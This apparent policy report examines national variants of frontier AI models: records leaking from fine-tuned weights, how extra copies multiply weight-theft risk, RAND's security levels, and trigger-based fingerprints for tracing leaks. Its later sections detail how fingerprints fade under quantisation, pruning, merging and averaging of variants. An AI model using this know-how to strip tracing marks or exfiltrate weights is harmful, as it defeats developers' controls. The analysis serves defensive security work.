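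Some less demanding measures reduce the risk but guarantee nothing. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training, reduced the success of the best attack on the news data by 0.154 with little loss of quality. Leaving certain layers out of the adapter helped almost as much, but made answers to the medical questions somewhat worse.

### Keeping the records out of the weights

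A ministry can also leave sensitive records out of training and put them in a store the model can search. The weights then contain nothing about the sealed witness. The store can check whether the person asking may see the file, which weights can't do, and the ministry can delete a record without retraining the model.

The store needs guarding like any other archive. The machine that runs the model still processes each retrieved passage, so a foreign host could see some of the records as officials use them. If the ministry also wants to teach the variant legal language and reasoning, it could train the variant on the public judgments and keep only the sealed versions in the store.

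### One file with two secrets

If the records have to go into the weights, the state has good reason to demand custody of the resulting model, because a developer that kept the weights could compare them with the base model and test them for particular names and files indefinitely. But after full fine-tuning or continued pretraining, those weights are also a copy of the base model, so the developer has equally good reason not to hand them over.

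*Offsite-Tuning* (2023) describes a way for a customer, such as a ministry, to tune a model without handing over its raw records or receiving the full model. The developer sends the customer a small trainable part of the model and a compressed stand-in for the rest. The customer tunes the small part against the stand-in and returns it, and the developer plugs it into the full model. But the developer then has both the tuned part and the base model, which is what membership inference requires. The stand-in also has to be weak enough not to give away the model, yet similar enough for the tuning to carry over.

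In *ObfuscaTune*, Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) try to hide the model from the data's owner and the data from the model's owner. They scramble most of the model and put about 5% of its weights in secure hardware on a third company's cloud. They tested this method only on versions of GPT-2, and it depends on hardware that someone with physical access may be able to attack.

For now, the more practical compromise is for the state to hold only an adapter, which also leaks less about the records than full fine-tuning. The conflict is hardest to avoid when a state wants to continue pretraining on a secret archive, because that produces a complete model. The Latvian courts don't need to do this. If they train on the published judgments and keep the sealed names in a data store, the ministry can no longer cite those names as a reason to hold the weights.

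## How national variants change the number of copies to protect

Each agreement to give a country its own version of a frontier model increases the risk that the model will be stolen, if the national variant contains the base model's abilities and is kept in a new place with its own chance of theft. On these assumptions, ten national variants would give a thief ten more chances to steal the model.

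A thief who steals a merged variant or a fully tuned model can run it almost as if it were the original, because it contains the base model's abilities. An adapter alone or a system prompt does not contain those abilities.

Whether a national variant puts weights in a new place depends on who hosts it. A developer can tune a model for Latvia and run it in Virginia on the same machines as the general model, or put an ordinary model in a new country, as OpenAI has done in the Emirates. Customisation affects the number of places mainly because a government with its own version, perhaps trained on its own records, has more reason to want it hosted domestically.

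New places do add risk, but some add far more than others.

### Ten countries, counted four ways

The table counts the copies of the base model that ten national variants would add to those the developer already has. Ten is a realistic number because OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase of its programme for governments.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Extra base copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adapters on one base model that the developer runs | 10 × 0 | 0 |
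| Ten merged variants, each in its own country | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| The same, with one backup of each | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| The same, with the previous model generation kept as well | 10 × 2 × 2 | 40 |

Adapters reduce the number of copies of the base model only if countries share machines. If the Latvian courts kept their adapter as a separate file but ran it in Riga, the machine there would also need the base model. Ten countries doing this would add ten copies of the base model, while ten countries sharing three regional data centres would add three.

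The known cases are closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Estonia's version of ChatGPT is probably a prompt, and Malta and Chile have announced no version of their own. The Emirates have at least one running copy of an OpenAI model. But governments and developers have little reason to publicise backups or old versions, so the true number of copies could be higher.

### Copies that are easy to miss

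Old versions accumulate because a model's tuning does not carry over to the next base model. The new model has different weights, often in matrices of a different size, so the developer has to tune again for each country. The old and new versions usually run side by side while users switch. A court might also want to keep the old version in case someone appeals a decision that relied on it. If ten countries retuned twice a year, kept one backup of each version and deleted nothing, they would have 120 base copies after three years. The oldest would be worth less to a thief, but some might still have dangerous abilities.

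Tuning also leaves behind checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during a run so that it can resume after a hardware failure. Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A two-day full fine-tuning run that saved a checkpoint every four hours would produce about twelve complete models.

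*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists leftover checkpoints among the places from which attackers could steal weights, along with backups unknown to the security team and copies that a researcher meant to delete. The same mistakes have exposed other kinds of data. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a test environment with weaker protection.

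AI companies have been careless in similar ways. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A less experienced partner might do the same.

The copies that serve users are easy to forget because they may never appear as files. Every server or group of servers that runs a model has to load all the model's weights into memory, so a busy national service with 200 such groups has 200 running copies. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a machine does not clear its graphics memory properly, the next customer may be able to read what remains. RAND notes that in January 2024 researchers disclosed such a flaw, LeftoverLocals, which could have exposed model weights.

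### How the chance of theft adds up

Suppose each copy has the same chance p of theft in a year, and a theft of one has no effect on the others. The chance that one copy stays safe is 1 − p, and the chance that all n stay safe is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a chance of 1% a year. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured figure.

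| Independent copies | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 40 | 33% |

Over five years, the chance that at least one of ten copies is stolen would reach about 40%. This is the right measure because a thief who breaks into any one of the ten data centres gets the whole model.

The figure for 40 copies is probably too high, because many of them would share a building. The formula works better if n is the number of separately guarded places. If a country keeps two model generations on the same machines, someone who breaks in can take both, and the second generation adds almost nothing to the chance of a break-in. With both generations in one building and the backups in another, ten countries would have 20 separate places, and the chance would be 18%. Counting each running copy separately would be absurd, because at 1% each, the 200 in a single data centre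 would give an 87% chance of theft every year.

Those places also differ a great deal in how secure they are. Suppose one of ten sites has a 10% chance of theft and the other nine have 0.5% each. Closing the weak site would cut the overall chance of a theft from 14% to 4.4%, while closing one of the others would cut it only to 13.5%. A developer would therefore gain far more from refusing one badly guarded site than from refusing several careful ones. The gap may be even wider in practice, because an intelligence service would look for the weak site instead of choosing at random.

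Shared software or staff links the sites' risks, which can lower or raise the chance of at least one theft. If all ten sites run the same software and the only realistic way in is a flaw in it, a flaw that exposes one site exposes them all. With a 1% chance that a thief finds such a flaw, the chance of at least one theft is 1%, rather than the 9.6% that ten independent 1% risks would give. But if each site has its own 1% risk and a maintenance team with access to all ten adds a separate 2% risk, the chance rises to 11.4%. Attackers also have reason to spend more time looking for a flaw that opens ten sites than for one that opens a single site.

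The added risk also depends on the developer's own security. If the developer's sites already had a 20% chance of theft, ten independent foreign sites with a 1% chance each would raise the total to about 28%. That adds about 8 points, compared with 9.6 if the developer's own copies were perfectly safe. When a developer's own security is poor, most of the risk therefore comes from its own sites rather than its foreign partners'. As its security improves, the partners' sites account for more of the remaining risk.

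### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The table lists the measures most directly relevant to copies. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

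| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, and a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, and regular searches for stray copies unless the system prevents them |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, and approval from several people for each new copy |
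| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |

RAND says many other protections depend on centralising the copies. At SL3, a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer, must be among those who approve a new copy, and no more than 20 people may be able to make copies. Ten national sites with three such people each would exceed that limit. RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights. It allows storage with a cloud company under strict conditions, so the rule need not exclude every outside data centre, but it is hard to reconcile with a partner being able to decrypt the model.

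Limits on outgoing data would make a central copy much harder to steal. In one of RAND's examples, a server that holds the weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave. RAND advises assuming that a thief might need only a tenth of the file's size or less, partly because a version with four bits per weight still works well. A tenth of a terabyte would still take more than 28 years. The same limit also prevents the server from sending a complete variant to a partner country. Someone has to authorise an exception or carry the file out on a disk, so the developer at least knows that the copy exists.

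The experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer needs to limit access to a few dozen people. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and wrote that more research was needed before a model protected at that level could serve users. National variants exist to serve users, so protecting them at SL5 would require that research.

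RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. It warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. With a national variant, the host government may be both the customer and the most capable potential thief. Unlike a foreign spy, it can order a data-centre operator to give it access.

### Later guidance and OpenAI's policy

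More recent work keeps RAND's preference for fewer places and spells out what each would need. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of an early standard for SL5, puts the systems that run or tune a protected model in isolated enclaves. Each enclave stays inside a single facility, and any transfer above its limit on outgoing data must go on encrypted disks. The standard allows several facilities, but each must meet all the requirements, including construction to the rules American intelligence agencies use for secret material, shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and a second person present in the most sensitive areas.

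The standard covers development, training and a developer's internal use, so it would not apply directly to a public service in another country. Still, it gives an idea of what ten equally safe foreign sites would involve. A developer could do all the national tuning inside one such enclave, but each variant it then sent abroad would lose that protection.

Centralisation also gives attackers one very attractive target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train frontier models. A fire or sabotage at a single site could also destroy more. This risk justifies keeping a backup elsewhere, but it only weakly supports running copies in ten countries, since each copy would be as useful to a thief as the original.

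Following the advice on backups, however, would increase the number of copies. A separate list of controls from RAND recommends regular backups of model weights in secure locations and a central inventory of models in production. Both are sensible, but an inventory limited to production models would miss backups and checkpoints. A developer with national variants would need a register of every complete weight file that records where it is, who can decrypt it and when it should be deleted.

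Weights are easier to centralise than knowledge. A July 2026 RAND report points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A partner that runs a closed model on its own machines may learn some of these techniques from the software, even if it never copies the weights.

Guo and Tomlinson find that AI data centres still lack established security standards. They describe a "trust dilemma" between the model's owner, the company that runs the data centre and the customers who use it, each of whom needs protection from the others. In a national deployment, the customer may also control the data centre, so the developer would be dealing with one partner that has both a customer's and an operator's access.

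OpenAI's published policy for its country deals is much less detailed. OpenAI promises a risk evaluation each time it deploys a new model but does not mention fine-tuned versions, so it is unclear whether a national variant of a model it has already reviewed would count as new. The policy also contains no limit on the number of copies and no commitment to delete old weights. OpenAI may have stricter internal rules, or negotiate these points in each contract.

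### Marks that identify a leaked variant

National variants may have one security advantage. Because they differ, a developer that finds a leaked copy may be able to tell which country it came from. The developer can make copies easier to trace by marking each customer's file differently, much as Mistral said it had marked the leaked Miqu model. A partner that knows its copy is traceable has more reason to guard it.

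One common kind of mark, called a fingerprint, is a planted response to a secret prompt. The developer might train the Latvian variant to answer one meaningless string with "amber heron" and the Greek variant to answer another with "silver gate". If a suspicious model appears online, the developer sends it every country's secret prompt and sees which one triggers its planted response. This test doesn't require access to the weights, so the developer can use it even if the thief offers the model only through a website.

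A thief can try to remove the mark by altering the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says researchers usually test a mark by fine-tuning the model further, quantising it, pruning it (removing the less important weights) or merging it with another model. They then count how often the secret prompts still produce the planted answers.

Quantisation seems to do little damage to fingerprints. *FPEdit* (2025) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) both report that their fingerprints survived it almost perfectly. *Prompt2Fingerprint* generates the marked weights from a text description, which could make it easier to give every customer a separate mark. Pruning can be more harmful. According to *CTCC* (2025), an older method called ProFlingo held up fairly well under tuning and merging but badly under pruning.

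The results for further tuning are mixed. In *DNF* (2026), researchers tuned marked models on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets. The HashChain method fell to 0%, while IF stayed at 100%. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of IF unreliable after tuning on sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The larger datasets may explain the difference, though the studies also used different models. KinGuard's own fingerprint did better than the older ones, and most of the models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* kept theirs almost perfectly. Nearly all these results come from researchers testing their own method against competitors, so they may overstate how well the new methods would work against a determined thief.

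Merging is a tougher test because it dilutes the mark. *FPEdit* combined a marked Llama 2 model with the unmarked chat version, and its fingerprints faded as the unmarked model's share grew. A method based on tokens the model had rarely seen in training still worked at every ratio. In *DNF*, the HashChain marks had largely vanished once the marked model's share fell to 50% or 60%, depending on the merging method. KinGuard's mark survived nearly intact when its creators merged a Llama 2 model with one specialised in mathematics.

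These experiments combine a marked model with one other. *EverTracer* (2025) does the same, and *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) varies the marked model's share from 10% to 90%. A thief with several national variants could instead average them all. In an average of ten, each country's marked variant would contribute only a tenth. If other variants dilute a mark as an unmarked model would, marks like HashChain's might disappear in an average of two.

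Overlapping marks could help the developer trace a stolen model made by averaging variants. Suppose the developer puts marks 1 and 2 in Latvia's variant, 1 and 3 in Greece's, and 2 and 3 in Jordan's. If a thief averages the Latvian and Greek variants, mark 1 keeps its full strength because both contain it, while the other two drop to half strength. If only mark 1 still works, the developer knows which two variants the thief had. With one mark for every pair of countries, ten countries would need 45 marks, and each variant would contain nine of them. Someone would have to test whether a model can hold that many marks without damage to the model or to the marks themselves.

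A thief with several national versions, each with its adapter merged into the weights, could also use the method of Horwitz and colleagues to recover the shared base model. If the developer had put each country's mark in its adapter, recovery would remove the marks along with the national changes. A mark in the base model would survive but would be the same for every country.

Even if a mark survives, it identifies only the file, not who stole it. If the Latvian variant had a running copy in Riga, a backup in another city and a master copy at the developer's office, a mark shared by all three would not show which one leaked. A dishonest insider at the developer could steal the master copy, and Latvia could be blamed. To tell the copies apart, the developer would need to give each one a separate mark.

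Tracing a leaked copy to its source is most useful against careless employees and partners who might sell or share a model. It is less useful against an intelligence service, which could use a stolen copy for years on its own machines, where nobody outside could test it. Finding the source also does not recover the weights, though it may help the developer decide which partner should not receive the next model.

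### Designs that need fewer copies

A developer can serve ten countries with far fewer than 40 extra copies. The table compares the main ways to do this, each of which involves some loss for the country.

| Design | Extra frontier base copies for ten countries | Main cost to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters on a shared base model | 0 with the developer's existing sites, or 3 with three regional sites | The developer or a regional host can cut it off |
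| Retrieval from a national document store | 0 if the developer hosts the model | The model learns no new language or skill |
| A smaller model in each country | 0, but ten copies of the smaller model | Less ability |
| A frontier model in each country, with expiry and no full backup | 10 | Regular renewal and a slower recovery from failures |

Separate adapters on a shared base model look best for most requests, because the developer then guards only one set of frontier weights. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of localised systems that still benefit from a global frontier model. Even if a country insists on local hosting, it can back up only the adapter, a file of a few gigabytes, and get the base model from the developer again if a machine fails. This avoids a backup copy of the frontier weights, but a government worried about being cut off might not accept depending on the developer for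 recovery.

With retrieval, the documents and the weights can be stored in different countries. Guo and Tomlinson note that retrieval databases usually run on an organisation's own computers or in a cloud, separate from the machines that run the model. A ministry could keep its archive in Riga and send the developer only the relevant passages, though the developer could see those passages.

A smaller local model is the natural choice for records that can't leave the country, and a ministry could use the hosted frontier model for everything else. If the small model's weights are already public, RAND sees no value in securing the extra copies. A ministry could get such a model from OpenAI, so it wouldn't need a second supplier. A small closed model would still need protection, especially if its developer had trained it for something dangerous, such as finding software flaws.

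When a country needs a frontier model on its own soil, setting an expiry date for each version reduces the number of copies to protect. If the two sides delete each old generation when its replacement arrives, the 40 copies in the earlier example fall to 20. If they also keep no full local backups, the number falls to 10. A time-limited decryption key would make an old version unreadable even if somebody forgot to delete it.

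Deletion is hard to prove, because a log can show that a technician erased a file but not that nobody copied it first. RAND cites several companies that discarded hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. It would be safer to keep the weights encrypted from the start and destroy every copy of the key at the end, which would make all the encrypted files useless, including forgotten backups. Witnesses from both sides could also watch the destruction of the drives. None of these steps would affect a copy that someone had decrypted earlier, so the developer would still have to trust the partner, or the hardware, for the whole time the model was running.
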